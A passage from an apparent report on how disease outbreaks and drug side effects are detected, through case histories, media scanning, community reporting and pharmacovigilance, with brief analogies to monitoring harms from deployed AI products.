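These figures don't show who noticed the disease. A newspaper counts as an informal source even if its reporter got the story from a district medical officer who had seen the weekly numbers rise. The 71% describes how news reached an office in Geneva, which had chosen those 246 reports from a much larger number. Only six of the events were in industrialised countries, because the team assumed those countries could manage by themselves.

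The advantage in speed is also smaller than the percentages suggest. Grein and colleagues found a median of 18 days between the start of an outbreak and the first report to WHO, and official and unofficial sources were about equally slow. In Mondor and colleagues' data, nongovernmental sources took a median of 23 days to make an outbreak public and governments took 33, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2012 informal reports preceded official ones by a median of about 30 hours, and for 18% of the outbreaks the official report came first by a day or more. Informal reports clearly alert WHO to many outbreaks that it would otherwise have heard about later or not at all, but the figures don't support the idea that officials seldom notice outbreaks.

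### AIDS in 1981

In early 1981 Michael Gottlieb, an immunologist in Los Angeles, was treating previously healthy young men for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Doctors then saw this lung infection almost only in people with severely weakened immune systems, such as cancer patients. Gottlieb called Wayne Shandera, a CDC epidemiologist working at the county health department. On June 5 CDC published *Pneumocystis Pneumonia—Los Angeles*, a short report on five patients at three hospitals. Two of the patients had died.

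Sandra Ford, a technician at CDC in Atlanta, had also become suspicious. She handled orders for pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia that only CDC supplied in the United States. Doctors who wanted the drug had to explain what was wrong with the patient. In April Ford told a supervisor about a run of unusual requests for young men with no known reason for a weak immune system. In July CDC reported 26 gay men in New York and California with Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that US doctors usually saw in much older men.

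Neither condition was on the list of diseases that health departments counted. Some deaths would have gone into the national pneumonia total, which was around 50,000 a year. By the square-root rule, chance alone would shift that total by more than 200, and a bad influenza season by far more, so a few dozen extra deaths would not have stood out.

The pentamidine orders served as an indicator, though nobody had set them up for that purpose. They worked because hardly any previously healthy young adult needed the drug. It also helped that one person read the reason for each order, since a monthly total of doses shipped might have looked like an ordinary rise in demand.

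It took weeks to confirm in 1981 that something strange was happening, but the cause wasn't found until 1983, when French researchers isolated the virus now called HIV. Most scientists accepted only in 1984 that it caused AIDS. Later genetic studies dated the virus's arrival in New York to about 1970, so it had been spreading in the country for roughly a decade before anyone recognised a pattern.

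### SARS in 2002 and 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong, China, on November 16, 2002. According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, GPHIN flagged the illness on November 27, when it looked like an outbreak of influenza.

WHO asked the Chinese government about the outbreak in December. The reply contained data from China's influenza monitoring sites, which showed a normal season. As far as anyone knows, those numbers were right, but they measured influenza, and the outbreak was a different disease.

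Doctors in Guangdong noticed that patients were infecting hospital staff. Provincial experts investigated a cluster in January 2003 and sent a warning to hospitals, but the news did not officially leave the province. On February 10 Stephen Cunnion, an American physician, wrote to ProMED, the email service for outbreak reports. An acquaintance from an online chat room for teachers had passed on a story that hospitals in Guangzhou had closed and people were dying. Cunnion asked if anyone knew more. The next day China announced 305 cases and five deaths.

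The illness still had no agreed cause. At the end of February, a hospital in Hanoi asked Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor, to look at a patient with severe pneumonia, and he alerted WHO as the disease spread among the hospital's staff. WHO issued a global alert on March 12, 105 days after GPHIN's first flag, and laboratories identified a new coronavirus later that month.

Online reports of SARS came before the official notice, in GPHIN's case by 76 days, but the early report achieved very little because WHO could check it only through the government concerned. WHO still depended on governments after SARS. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* describes how WHO's Western Pacific office followed up bird flu rumours. An officer emailed or phoned the WHO office in the country, which asked the national health authorities. WHO expected the authorities to show that they had investigated properly,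 and it sometimes helped with laboratory tests.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the exchange of December 2002 by forwarding a strange complaint to the company and accepting the company's usual metrics as an answer.

### Vaping lung injury in 2019

In July 2019 doctors at a children's hospital in Milwaukee told the Wisconsin health department about several teenagers with severe lung damage. The patients looked as if they had a bad infection, but tests didn't find one. They had all vaped. The state sent a warning to clinicians before the end of the month, and similar reports soon came from Illinois and elsewhere.

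Layden, Ghinai and colleagues (2019) described the first 53 patients in *Pulmonary Illness Related to E-Cigarette Use in Illinois and Wisconsin*. The patients' median age was 19, and 84% said they had vaped products containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. The researchers also checked records that Illinois emergency departments had been sending to the state, and found that the rate of visits for severe respiratory illness from June to August 2019 was twice that of the same months in 2018.

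This time an indicator did rise, but it was doctors who raised the alarm. The United States had no diagnostic code for lung injury from vaping until April 2020, and an increase in breathing problems has many possible explanations. The doctors had the advantage of being able to question each patient. Once they suspected vaping, as doctors had suspected thalidomide decades earlier, the old records could be used to show how large the problem was.

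Layton, of New York City's health department, told a National Academies workshop that the city's symptom counts had been most useful for following citywide seasonal outbreaks such as influenza, and less useful for finding local ones. This is another good reason for anyone monitoring AI to keep detailed, searchable records, even before they know what to search for.

Investigators took about five months to identify the cause. In December researchers reported finding vitamin E acetate, an oily additive in many illicit THC products, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and from none of the healthy people in the comparison group. By February 2020 the CDC had counted 2,807 patients who had been hospitalized or died, including 68 deaths.

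### COVID-19 in December 2019

On December 26, 2019, Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist in Wuhan, saw an elderly couple with pneumonia and unusual scans. Zhang asked their son to have a scan too. He felt fine but had the same pattern in his lungs, which suggested an infectious disease. Zhang reported the family to the hospital on December 27, and the hospital told the local disease control centre. Doctors elsewhere in the city were also finding patients with a similar pneumonia, many of whom worked at one seafood market.

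After SARS, China set up a broad reporting category for unexplained cases, called "pneumonia of unknown cause." Before using it, doctors had to rule out ordinary explanations, partly by giving antibiotics for several days and seeing no improvement. The first warnings of COVID-19 went from hospitals to local officials instead, and the category made little difference in the days when it mattered most.

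Death counts would have revealed the outbreak even later. The 2021 WHO-China joint study found that pneumonia deaths in Wuhan rose steeply in the third week of January, about three weeks after Zhang's report.

On December 30 Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and copies appeared online within hours. ProMED published a request for information that night. The city announced 27 cases the next day. WHO staff saw the announcement and the online reports, asked China for details on January 1 and received them on January 3. China announced on January 9 that the cause was a new coronavirus, but confirmed only on January 20 that it was spreading between people. The cluster was verified much faster than in the case of SARS, and the harmful delay came afterwards, in establishing how dangerous the disease was.

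Li Wenliang, a Wuhan eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat on December 30. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading false statements. It is hard to know how many other doctors stayed quiet as a result.

Open reporting also became harder to use as more people reported. *SARS to novel coronavirus* says that informal reports gave early indications of cases outside Wuhan, but that ProMED was finding it increasingly difficult to absorb all the information it received.

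### Canada's network stops sending alerts

GPHIN, the Canadian system that had flagged SARS so early, should have been well placed to do the same for COVID-19. In July 2020 Canada's *Globe and Mail* newspaper reported that the network had sent its international subscribers no alerts since May 2019. Its analysts by then needed senior managers' approval to send one. Alerts resumed that August, and the government appointed an independent panel to investigate.

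The panel's final report (2021) was less critical than the newspaper coverage. GPHIN had picked up news of the Wuhan pneumonia on December 30 and included it in the next morning's summary for Canadian officials. The panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak sooner. An alert on December 31 would have told WHO about an outbreak it had just learned of from other sources.

The part of GPHIN that passed findings on to people outside the government had stopped working for seven months before the pandemic, without a public explanation. In an ordinary year, few people would have noticed. As when a clinic sends in no form, the lack of reports could be mistaken for having nothing to report. Canada's Auditor General also found that the public health agency kept rating the risk from the virus as low until mid-March 2020, so an earlier warning might not have changed much.

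### Signals that led nowhere

*Earlier Outbreak Detection* (Steele, Orefuwa and colleagues, 2020) breaks detection into five steps. Someone local notices something strange and reports it, and a local team assesses the report. It then goes to a higher level, where someone else assesses it and recognises an outbreak. A signal can get lost at any step, and Bruckner and Checchi's tables contain several examples.

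In Chad in 2005, clinics were reporting many measles cases, but nobody was analysing the figures. A vaccination officer from Médecins Sans Frontières happened to notice them during a visit.

In the Sudanese state of South Kordofan, also in 2005, health officers promptly reported patients with jaundice. Officials decided it was dengue and didn't pursue laboratory tests at first. The disease was yellow fever, which was confirmed more than a month after the report. An article on outbreaks of unknown cause from the New York Academy of Sciences makes the general point that "familiar diseases can mask unusual patterns."

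The worst case was in Angola. In October 2004, hospital staff in Uíge province raised concerns about an unusual, severe illness. An officer from the polio programme investigated in November, and samples sent to CDC tested negative for Ebola-like viruses. Similar cases continued in small numbers. In March 2005 health workers began to die, and new samples tested positive for Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Investigators later identified 102 cases dating back to October 2003. Staff had noticed and reported the illness, but the negative result seems to have halted the investigation for four months.

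Nine years later, Ebola spread in West Africa for three months before a laboratory confirmed it. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

Steele and colleagues asked 52 officials and specialists from southeast Europe, the Middle East and Africa what earlier detection would require. Overall, the participants mentioned clear laws, procedures and responsibilities more often than laboratories or other technical capacity. These are opinions from two workshops, so they can't establish what would have saved time in a real outbreak. But they fit the case histories, in which someone had usually seen the problem well before anyone with authority acted.

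### What detection stories can establish

A single case history can prove that a way of noticing new diseases is possible. The 1981 case proved that a technician who reads drug orders can notice one. But case histories are a poor guide to how often this works, because of how people choose them.

The most obvious gap in these case histories is false alarms, which hardly anyone writes about. Besides their 246 published reports, Grein and colleagues' team followed up 69 others that had seemed important. Of these, 58 turned out not to be outbreaks or not to matter internationally, four had no basis, including two rumours of smallpox, and seven remained unresolved. If a health department takes 1,000 calls about odd clusters for every one that leads to a new disease, a historian will describe only that one, making the positive predictive value look like 100%.

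Outbreaks that nobody noticed are missing too, and so are many that ended quickly. Bruckner and Checchi point out that researchers are more likely to write about a large epidemic than about a small one that a local team caught early and contained. They could not tell which way this biased their results. Only one of the 58 reports in their review came from the affected country's government.

Stories about alert doctors also leave out the many doctors who noticed nothing. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see a patient with a new disease, and each independently has a 1% chance of finding it strange enough to report. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99.99%, but on average 990 will say nothing. A history that mentions only a doctor who reported the disease would make doctors look very observant, when detection was likely mainly because so many of them saw a case.

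Testing a system against an independent list of outbreaks gives a better estimate of its sensitivity, which can be low. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* reports a detection rate of only about 30% for Ebola. Measuring positive predictive value requires a log of every report received, what the staff did about it, and how it turned out, which the famous cases rarely include.

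## Media scanning and community reporting tested against reference records

Researchers have tested two kinds of event-based surveillance against reference records, the independent lists of true events that the famous case histories lack. One is software that scans the world's news for signs of disease, and the other is a network of volunteers and health workers who report what they see in their villages and clinics. Published predictive values range from 3% to 49%, and much of the difference comes from what each team counted.

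### How a news story reaches an analyst

HealthMap, Harvard University's scanning system, collects articles from news aggregators such as Google News, posts from ProMED, and alerts validated by official bodies. According to *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022), an algorithm then filters out irrelevant articles. The rest are sorted by disease and country, so a user can search for reports of human influenza in Brazil, for example. Barboza and colleagues class HealthMap as partly moderated by people, whereas GPHIN and ProMED rely on human moderators throughout and some other systems are fully automatic.

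Removing duplicates is a large part of the work. HealthMap held 31,796 records on influenza in 24 countries over six and a half years, and Ganser and colleagues removed 9,012 of them because they shared an ID number with another record. Matching ID numbers removes repeated records but leaves in separate newspaper stories about the same outbreak.

WHO launched Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) in November 2017 with several other public health organisations. EIOS gathers items from scanning systems, including HealthMap, removes duplicates and posts the rest on a shared platform. By 2022 it was drawing on more than 15,000 sources, according to Fanelli and colleagues. Analysts still have to read the items, decide which ones matter and get them verified.

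These systems feed one another. ProMED has used automated web searches since 2007 through a collaboration with HealthMap, according to *Infectious disease outbreaks among forcibly displaced persons*. HealthMap takes in ProMED's posts, and EIOS takes in HealthMap's, so reports of the same outbreak on all three may come from one newspaper article. ProMED does add expert review, since specialists who know the disease or the region screen each report and often comment on it before it goes out.

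### Counting influenza stories in 24 countries

Ganser and colleagues ran the broadest test of the two systems. They chose seasonal influenza because FluNet, WHO's public database of laboratory-confirmed cases, provides a good reference record that most countries update weekly. The test covered 24 countries from 15 influenza transmission zones, including Nigeria, Vietnam, Sweden and the United States.

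The team totaled the influenza reports for each week, covering 341 weeks for HealthMap and 109 for EIOS. They then used an algorithm to find weeks when the average weekly count shifted. The first shift on a rising curve marked the start of an outbreak, and the last shift on the falling curve marked its end. The team applied the same method to the FluNet counts and compared the dates.

The news totals showed an outbreak at some point during 175 of 238 real outbreaks (73.5%). The news signal began within two weeks of the true start, before or after, in only 22 cases (9.2%). The figure of 238 appears to combine the tests of both systems, so an outbreak in 2018 could be counted twice.

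The researchers chose the two-week window because official influenza data usually arrive more than two weeks late, so an alert inside the window would have come before the official data. They treated alerts before the window as probable false alarms. In the United States, HealthMap detected all seven outbreaks with 94% of their duration still to run, but only two of the detections counted as timely. Some of the others had probably come too early to count.

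Results varied widely between countries. In India, HealthMap detected 55% of outbreaks with half of their duration left. It detected no outbreak on time in 12 of the 24 countries, and EIOS detected none on time in 19. Predictive value ranged from 9% to 100% for HealthMap and from 0% to 100% for EIOS. The extremes for EIOS mean little because it had only two or three outbreaks to find in many countries. For example, its 50% timely detection rate in France represents one outbreak out of two.

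HealthMap did not search in the official language of 12 of the countries, and it collected few reports there. But the search language did not explain the differences in performance once the team allowed for other factors, and Bulgaria, one of the 12, was among the three countries where HealthMap did best at timely detection. With only 24 countries in the analysis, though, a real effect of language could easily have gone unnoticed. HealthMap caught more outbreaks in more developed countries and raised its alerts earlier where it had more reports.

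The 9.2% figure is a poor guide to how well analysts would notice something strange. A weekly count of articles filed under "influenza" is an indicator, even though the articles come from an event-based system. Newspapers also have little reason to report the winter's first ordinary influenza cases, and are more likely to write about them once hospitals fill up. An analyst using EIOS doesn't have to wait for the count to rise, since one report of unexplained deaths in a village can be enough to start an inquiry. Ganser and colleagues expected scanning to do better on rarer and more newsworthy diseases such as Ebola. Their result is still a good reason not to track a familiar problem by counting the news stories that mention it, which is tempting with the AI incident databases that researchers have since tested in a similar way.

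### Searching for events one at a time

The test of scanning systems on bird flu, which Barboza and colleagues ran in two ways, came closer to what analysts do. The first way used only what the systems flagged as possible bird flu during March 2010, and gave the 31% to 38% for single systems and 72% for all six together. In the second, they searched seven systems by hand for each of the 29 official events. Single systems found between 38% and 72% of the events, and together they found 27 (93%), on average 10.2 days before the official report.

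Part of the gap arises because the first method excluded anything the systems had picked up before March 1. The rest suggests that the databases already held reports of many events, which someone could find if they knew what to search for but might miss when reading the daily stream. Six of the events appeared in only one of the seven systems.

The pooled predictive value of 3% also makes the systems look less accurate than they were. The team counted 767 of the 788 flagged items as false positives, but few of these were false rumours. Many repeated a story the same system already had, or were true reports that came after the official announcement. They were still a burden for the analyst, because the seven systems produced 1,154 documents about one disease in one month, or 37 a day.

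The Netherlands Early Warning Committee screens ten international sources every week and publishes alerts for Dutch health experts. Bijkerk, Monnier and colleagues (2017), in *ECDC Round Table Report and ProMed-mail most useful international information sources*, traced 178 of its alerts back to those sources. The Round Table Report of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) had carried 140 of the threats (79%), and ProMED had carried 121 (68%). These figures can help a national team choose which sources to read, but they cannot be used to estimate how many threats the committee missed, because the reference record consists of alerts the committee issued after reading the same ten sources.

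None of these studies tested whether anyone would notice an unidentified disease. *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) came closest. It found 371 reports that ProMED had first classed as undiagnosed disease between 2007 and 2018, about 31 a year, of which 34% later received a diagnosis. The 34% is not a predictive value, because an illness that nobody identified may still have been real. There is also no list of all the world's undiagnosed outbreaks to compare the 371 reports with.

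### Four predictive values for community reporting

Evaluations of community reporting give predictive values that differ by a factor of nearly nine. The table shows what each team divided by what.

| Place and period | Starting number | What counted as true | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2015 | 287 people who met the criteria for a suspected, probable or confirmed Ebola case | A positive laboratory test | 5.6% (16) |
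| Vietnam, 2016–2017 | 2,520 signals that local health stations sent to districts | District staff verified an event | 7% (176) |
| Doolo zone, Ethiopia, 2019–2021 | 916 signals from community informants | Staff verified an event | 14% (129) |
| Ghana, 2018–2019 | 649 signals from volunteers | Staff verified that the event had happened | 48.8% (317) |

The Sierra Leone figures come from Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015*. Aid organisations and the health ministry trained 7,416 people to phone a supervisor if they saw one of six warning signs, such as two sick or dead people in one household, or anything else unusual. In seven months they raised 12,126 alerts, mostly about deaths. The 5.6% is the share of people meeting a case definition who tested positive. Across all 12,126 alerts, there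 were 16 positive tests, or one per 758 alerts.

Ghana used a much easier standard. Merali, Asiedu-Bekoe and colleagues (2020), in *Community-based surveillance advances the Global Health Security Agenda in Ghana*, counted a signal as an event once staff had verified that it was not a false alarm. Of the 317 events, 150 were suspected rabies and other animal bites, which are fairly easy to verify. Another 134 were cases of vaccine-preventable diseases, most of them only suspected. Staff took specimens from 126 of these patients, but the records contain no laboratory result for 123 of them, so Ghana could have counted hardly any of these cases by the Sierra Leone standard.

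In Doolo zone, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) gathered reports from semi-nomadic herders by phone and over tea. Baertlein, Dubad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, give 14% as the overall share of signals that proved real, but that figure covers only signals from community informants. Across all sources, 168 of 1,010 signals were real, or 17%. The rate also varied by subject. Staff verified 26 of 54 signals about measles, which has a recognisable rash, but only one of 150 signals about deaths. Signals from other agencies proved real 60% of the time, presumably because those agencies had already done some checking.

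Vietnam's 7% is low partly because it counts only the reports that districts judged to be events. *Event-Based Surveillance at Community and Healthcare Facilities, Vietnam, 2016–2017* (Clara, Do and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in four provinces in which local health stations were supposed to filter out harmless rumours before telling the district. The districts judged that 93% of the reports they received were not events.

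The same set of alerts can produce very different predictive values. About one in 240 of the Ebola alerts from the Democratic Republic of the Congo led to a confirmed or probable case. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* covers the same alerts and reports a predictive value of 49.4%. This is the share of staff-validated alerts that met the written definition of a suspected case, a lower standard than a confirmed or probable case. Staff validated 84.6% of the alerts that met that definition, which the evaluation reports as its sensitivity. That figure excludes Ebola patients for whom nobody raised an alert.

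The share of alerts that are confirmed also depends on how common the disease is. *The Ebola virus disease outbreak in Tonkolili district, Sierra Leone* reports that 454 of the district's 4,550 alerts (10%) between July 2014 and June 2015 were confirmed Ebola. The community network there started in late February 2015, when the epidemic was fading. By the end of September it had raised 1,535 alerts about sickness and death and found three cases.

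Only the Sierra Leone team could estimate sensitivity for the community network's main target. The network had found 16 (30%) of the 53 confirmed cases that the national system recorded in the nine districts. Ratnayake and colleagues say this is low for a system working alone, but the network supplemented contact tracing, clinics and a telephone hotline. The network's count also excluded three patients whom community monitors, who doubled as contact tracers, reported through the tracing system during six weeks in one district. Merali and colleagues made a related comparison in Ghana, where volunteers had detected 87 (26%) of the 335 cases of four diseases in the routine records. In three regions, they had detected none of the 92 cases.

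### Reports that fit no category

All of these networks gave people a list of things to look for, but those in Sierra Leone, Doolo and Ghana also let them report things that weren't on it.

Monitors in Sierra Leone put 95% of their alerts in the "other" category. Most of these alerts reported deaths, usually with too little detail to show whether any of the six warning signs applied. An open category that receives nearly all alerts gives little help to the people sorting them. But monitors in two districts also used it to report three clusters of measles, which they had not been asked to look for, and health teams isolated patients and vaccinated children.

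The evaluators heard about the measles from staff. The network's records could log only Ebola outbreaks, so the predictive value does not count the measles reports as correct. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for novel harms, because any discovery other than the expected harm counts as an error in such a score.

In MSF's system in Doolo, reports from community informants led to 46 alerts, meaning verified events that called for action. Eleven of these concerned COVID-19, floods, water shortages or a lack of health care, none of which was on the list that MSF and the communities had agreed on. Community health workers also made weekly counts of named diseases. Over the two years these counts produced 32 signals and one alert, and Baertlein and colleagues concluded that MSF could drop the counts without losing much.

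In Ghana, the list included an open-ended item, "any event in the community that causes public anxiety". All six reports of unexpected animal deaths came in under it. Volunteers can use this item by noticing how their neighbours are reacting, without knowing anything about disease. An AI company could ask its support staff a similar question, such as whether any conversation that week had worried them.

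### How fast the reports were

Community networks can be very quick once someone notices a problem. In September 2016 a Vietnamese village health worker learned that two guests from a wedding meal had diarrhoea and vomiting, and called the local health station half an hour later. Investigators found 93 more people ill, 38 of them in hospital, and began a response within three hours of the worker's discovery. Across the pilot, the average time from detection to response was under 48 hours, although only 24 of the 43 districts returned their data. In Ghana, reports of 89% of events with usable dates reached the district within a day.

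These times start when someone noticed the problem, and a harm may have gone on for weeks before that. Clara and colleagues had no earlier data for comparison, so the belief that the pilot sped up detection rests on the opinions of participants, about 87% of whom agreed that it had.

The Sierra Leone study measured the time from first symptom to detection. The community network found four of the six patients who had no known link to other cases, one to three days after they fell ill. Other parts of the national system found the remaining two after five and seven days. Community networks should be good at finding such patients early, but six patients are far too few to establish that they are.

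Fast reporting also achieves little if the response is slow. MSF verified 81% of its community signals within 24 hours, yet the median time from report to response was nine days. Baertlein and colleagues attributed the delays to operational problems with security and resources.

### Counts of symptoms

Syndromic surveillance has a longer record of evaluation. In *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* (2022), Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of early warning systems, many of them syndromic. The system seemed to work on its own in 42 studies and was useful as a complement to other surveillance in 16. These totals rely heavily on the original researchers' judgments of the systems, and the studies had no common reference record.

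In Italy, emergency department counts of measles-like illness twice crossed their threshold before the first official notification, by 54 and 11 days. An Australian system that tracked children's coughs did not detect whooping cough earlier than ordinary reporting, partly because a respiratory virus was also making the counts rise and fall. In Britain, researchers tested whether calls to a national health helpline would have revealed a past outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal disease. Even if nine in ten patients had called, the chance of detecting the outbreak before officials learned of it was only about one in two.

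A pilot in Papua New Guinea had much better figures. Nine clinics and hospitals used mobile phones to send weekly counts of syndromes such as watery diarrhoea and fever with a rash. *Mobile Phone–based Syndromic Surveillance System, Papua New Guinea* (Rosewell, Ropa and colleagues, 2013) reports an average delay of 2.4 days, against 84 for the national health information system, and a sensitivity for measles of 95%, against 26% for the existing hospital-based system. The 95% comes from dividing the pilot's 18 suspected cases by the 19 in the national records. One of the 18 came from a hospital where the national records had none, so at most 17 can be patients who also appear in those records.

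Nobody fully investigated any of the 18 cases. Soon after their training, the staff found three people with sudden paralysis and a patient with haemorrhagic fever, which led to three confirmed cases of a severe form of dengue that the country rarely reported. They reported both findings by other routes. Meckawy and colleagues describe something similar in Westchester County, New York, where phone calls from emergency departments revealed several unusual events over nine months. The training and regular contact may have helped as much as the weekly numbers.

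### What the pooled estimate is worth

The most recent attempt to combine such results, *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (November 2026), reports a pooled predictive value of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.66).

The studies behind this average have very little in common. They cover text-message reports of disease in Yemen, an automatic system in China, a hospital system in the Netherlands and the Ebola volunteers in Sierra Leone. Individual values range from 0.06 to 0.95, and 100% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, by the review's estimate. Leaving out one study at a time gives averages between 0.26 and 0.43, and a model that assumes the same true value for every system gives 0.87.

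The inputs may also be unreliable. The review's only author did not register the protocol in advance and had no co-author to catch errors in copying numbers from the papers. One value, 7.4%, appears to be the share of patients at Ghanaian clinics who tested positive for influenza, not a rate of true alerts. A table entry also contains the words "Conversation History" in place of a reference, which looks like a leftover from a chatbot.

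The review also contrasts a detection rate of about 97% for international health threats with one of 30% for Ebola, and these figures need the same care. The 97% seems to come from the Dutch committee's alerts, which were almost certain to appear in the sources the committee had read. The 30% is the 16 of 53 patients in Sierra Leone, so it measures the share of individual cases that one supplementary network found, not how often surveillance systems detect Ebola outbreaks.

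A health department planning a new system would learn more from the one or two studies that resemble its situation than from the average.

### When a low predictive value is worth paying for

Sensitivity, false alarms and speed trade off against one another. Ghana's health service tightened its definitions after the first phase to make the signals more specific. During the second phase the number of signals fell, and the share that proved real reached 79% in March 2019. Volunteers may have learned to leave out false alarms, or they may have stopped reporting some real events. Nobody had a reference record that could distinguish these explanations, and the rise in that share between the two quarters was small enough to be chance.

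Whether to accept more false alarms depends on what a check costs and what a discovery is worth. If checking one signal costs C, and catching one real event early is worth B, then checking is worthwhile when:

predictive value × B > C

The break-even predictive value is therefore C / B. If early detection saves $10,000 and a phone call costs $10, it pays to call about every signal as long as at least one in 1,000 is real. If each check requires a $200 journey, at least one in 50 has to be real.

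Sierra Leone's network cost about $1.3 million to set up and $129,000 a month to run. Over seven months, the total was roughly $2.2 million, or about $180 per alert and nearly $140,000 per confirmed case. Stopping one chain of Ebola infections could easily be worth that much, but half of the 16 patients were already dead when the network found them. Negative tests on people who had died of other causes were also useful, because they gave the authorities evidence that Ebola was gone from a district.

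The system's late start was a bigger problem than its predictive value. *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone* reports that logistical problems delayed full operation until June 2015, after the epidemic had peaked. Most of the set-up cost went on training people and buying phones and motorbikes during the emergency. A network that already existed would have found many more real cases per alert.

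If 60 signals arrive each day and staff can check only 20, a real one may also wait behind false ones, and the system loses the speed that justified it. Quick early checks can reduce this delay. In Doolo, staff who knew the communities discarded 74% of signals before formal verification. Of all 1,010 signals, 58 (6%) led to an alert, compared with 22% of the 265 that passed this first check. However, staff may discard signals at this stage because they look unfamiliar, and MSF did not keep complete records of why signals were rejected.

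False alarms and unanswered reports also have drawbacks for the people who send them. Ratnayake and colleagues suspected that monitors reported few illnesses because they feared their neighbours' reaction if the patient turned out not to have Ebola. In Doolo, herders reported sick camels and were disappointed when nothing happened, as MSF had no means of treating the animals. People who get no answer may well stop calling, and a serious problem they notice later could then go unreported.

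*Event-based surveillance at health facility and community level* (Kuehne, 2019), a systematic review of low- and middle-income countries, recommends starting where outbreaks are likely and routine surveillance is weak. This makes sense because an extra report is worth most where no other system would have caught the event. The same reasoning suggests that an AI company should tolerate a low predictive value for complaints that fit no category. Reading 1,000 of them at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is worthwhile if even one is the first sign of a serious harm. There is little point in chasing every complaint about a minor fault that a metric already tracks well.

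## Voluntary reports of drug and vaccine harms

Developers test a new medicine, like a new AI model, on a limited group. Millions of people then start using it, many of them unlike the people in the tests, and some harms appear only then. Doctors understand a medicine's common side effects fairly well when it goes on sale but know much less about rare effects and those that take years to develop, according to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including any cases.

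For about 60 years, drug regulators have tried to close this gap by asking people to report anything that looks like a side effect. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company can change a chatbot overnight, while a drug stays the same. But few open reporting channels have run for so long, and researchers have studied this one closely.

### Thalidomide and the schemes that followed

In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide in more than 50 countries as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. By 1959, cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation in which a baby's limbs are short or missing, had begun to appear in Germany. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that the drug harmed 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died. The United States avoided most of this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data inadequate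 and withheld approval.

In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to the medical journal *The Lancet* about a possible link between thalidomide and birth defects. He usually saw malformations in about 1.5% of babies, but in up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken the drug, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. A German doctor named Lenz suggested the same link that year.

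One obstetrician could see the pattern because the effect was so large. At a malformation rate of 1.5%, only about one in 5,000 groups of 20 births would include four or more malformed babies. If the drug had raised the rate from 1.5% to 2%, McBride could not have noticed.

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in the mid-1960s. The chairman of the new drug safety committee asked doctors and dentists to report any unexpected reaction, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*. Members of the public can now report too, and drug companies must do so by law. The scheme asks for reports of every suspected reaction to new medicines, which carry a black triangle on their labels, but only of serious or unexpected reactions to established ones. This keeps the number of reports manageable while still collecting unexpected reactions.

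WHO began pooling national reports in 1968 with ten countries. By 2019 the programme had 165 members, as *WHODrug* records.

### What the reports have achieved

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every prescription medicine that companies or regulators had withdrawn for safety reasons since 1950. For each, they recorded the strongest kind of evidence available before the first withdrawal. This was case reports for 330 of the 462 medicines (71%), randomised trials for 27, and systematic reviews for six.

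The "case reports" level in their grading scheme also includes case-control studies, so some of the 330 withdrawals may have been based on more than doctors' letters. The share of withdrawn medicines at this level also fell over time, from 85% of those launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group included only 26 medicines.

The review covers only harms that somebody noticed and that were serious enough to end in withdrawal, so 71% is not the share of all drug harms that voluntary reports find. Some of the withdrawals may also have been mistakes. Regulators or companies withdrew 179 of the medicines in only one country, so authorities elsewhere had either reached a different view or never approved them.

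The first report of the reaction appeared in the medical literature a median of eight years after launch, and the first country withdrew the medicine a median of six years after that report. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four years and three. Part of that improvement probably comes from how the list was built. A drug launched in 2005 could be on it only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so slower discoveries about recent drugs are missing. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that drugs with an earlier first report were not withdrawn any sooner after that report.

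### How much goes unreported

The usual source on under-reporting is a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The studies compared voluntary reports with the reactions found by closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices.

Reporting rates vary widely around that median, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, however, reports existed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Because of this variation, multiplying a count of reports by 17 does not give a reliable figure for the true total.

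The 94% also refers to known, suspected or expected reactions. A doctor who sees an unknown reaction may fail to connect it with the drug, or may be surprised enough to report it at once. The review doesn't show which is more common.

Even so, a channel that receives 6% of cases can work quite well as an alarm. A new reaction would have to affect about 90 people to give a 90% chance of at least three reports, compared with 2,700 in the earlier chatbot example, where one affected person in 500 reported the harm.

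### Looking for patterns in the reports

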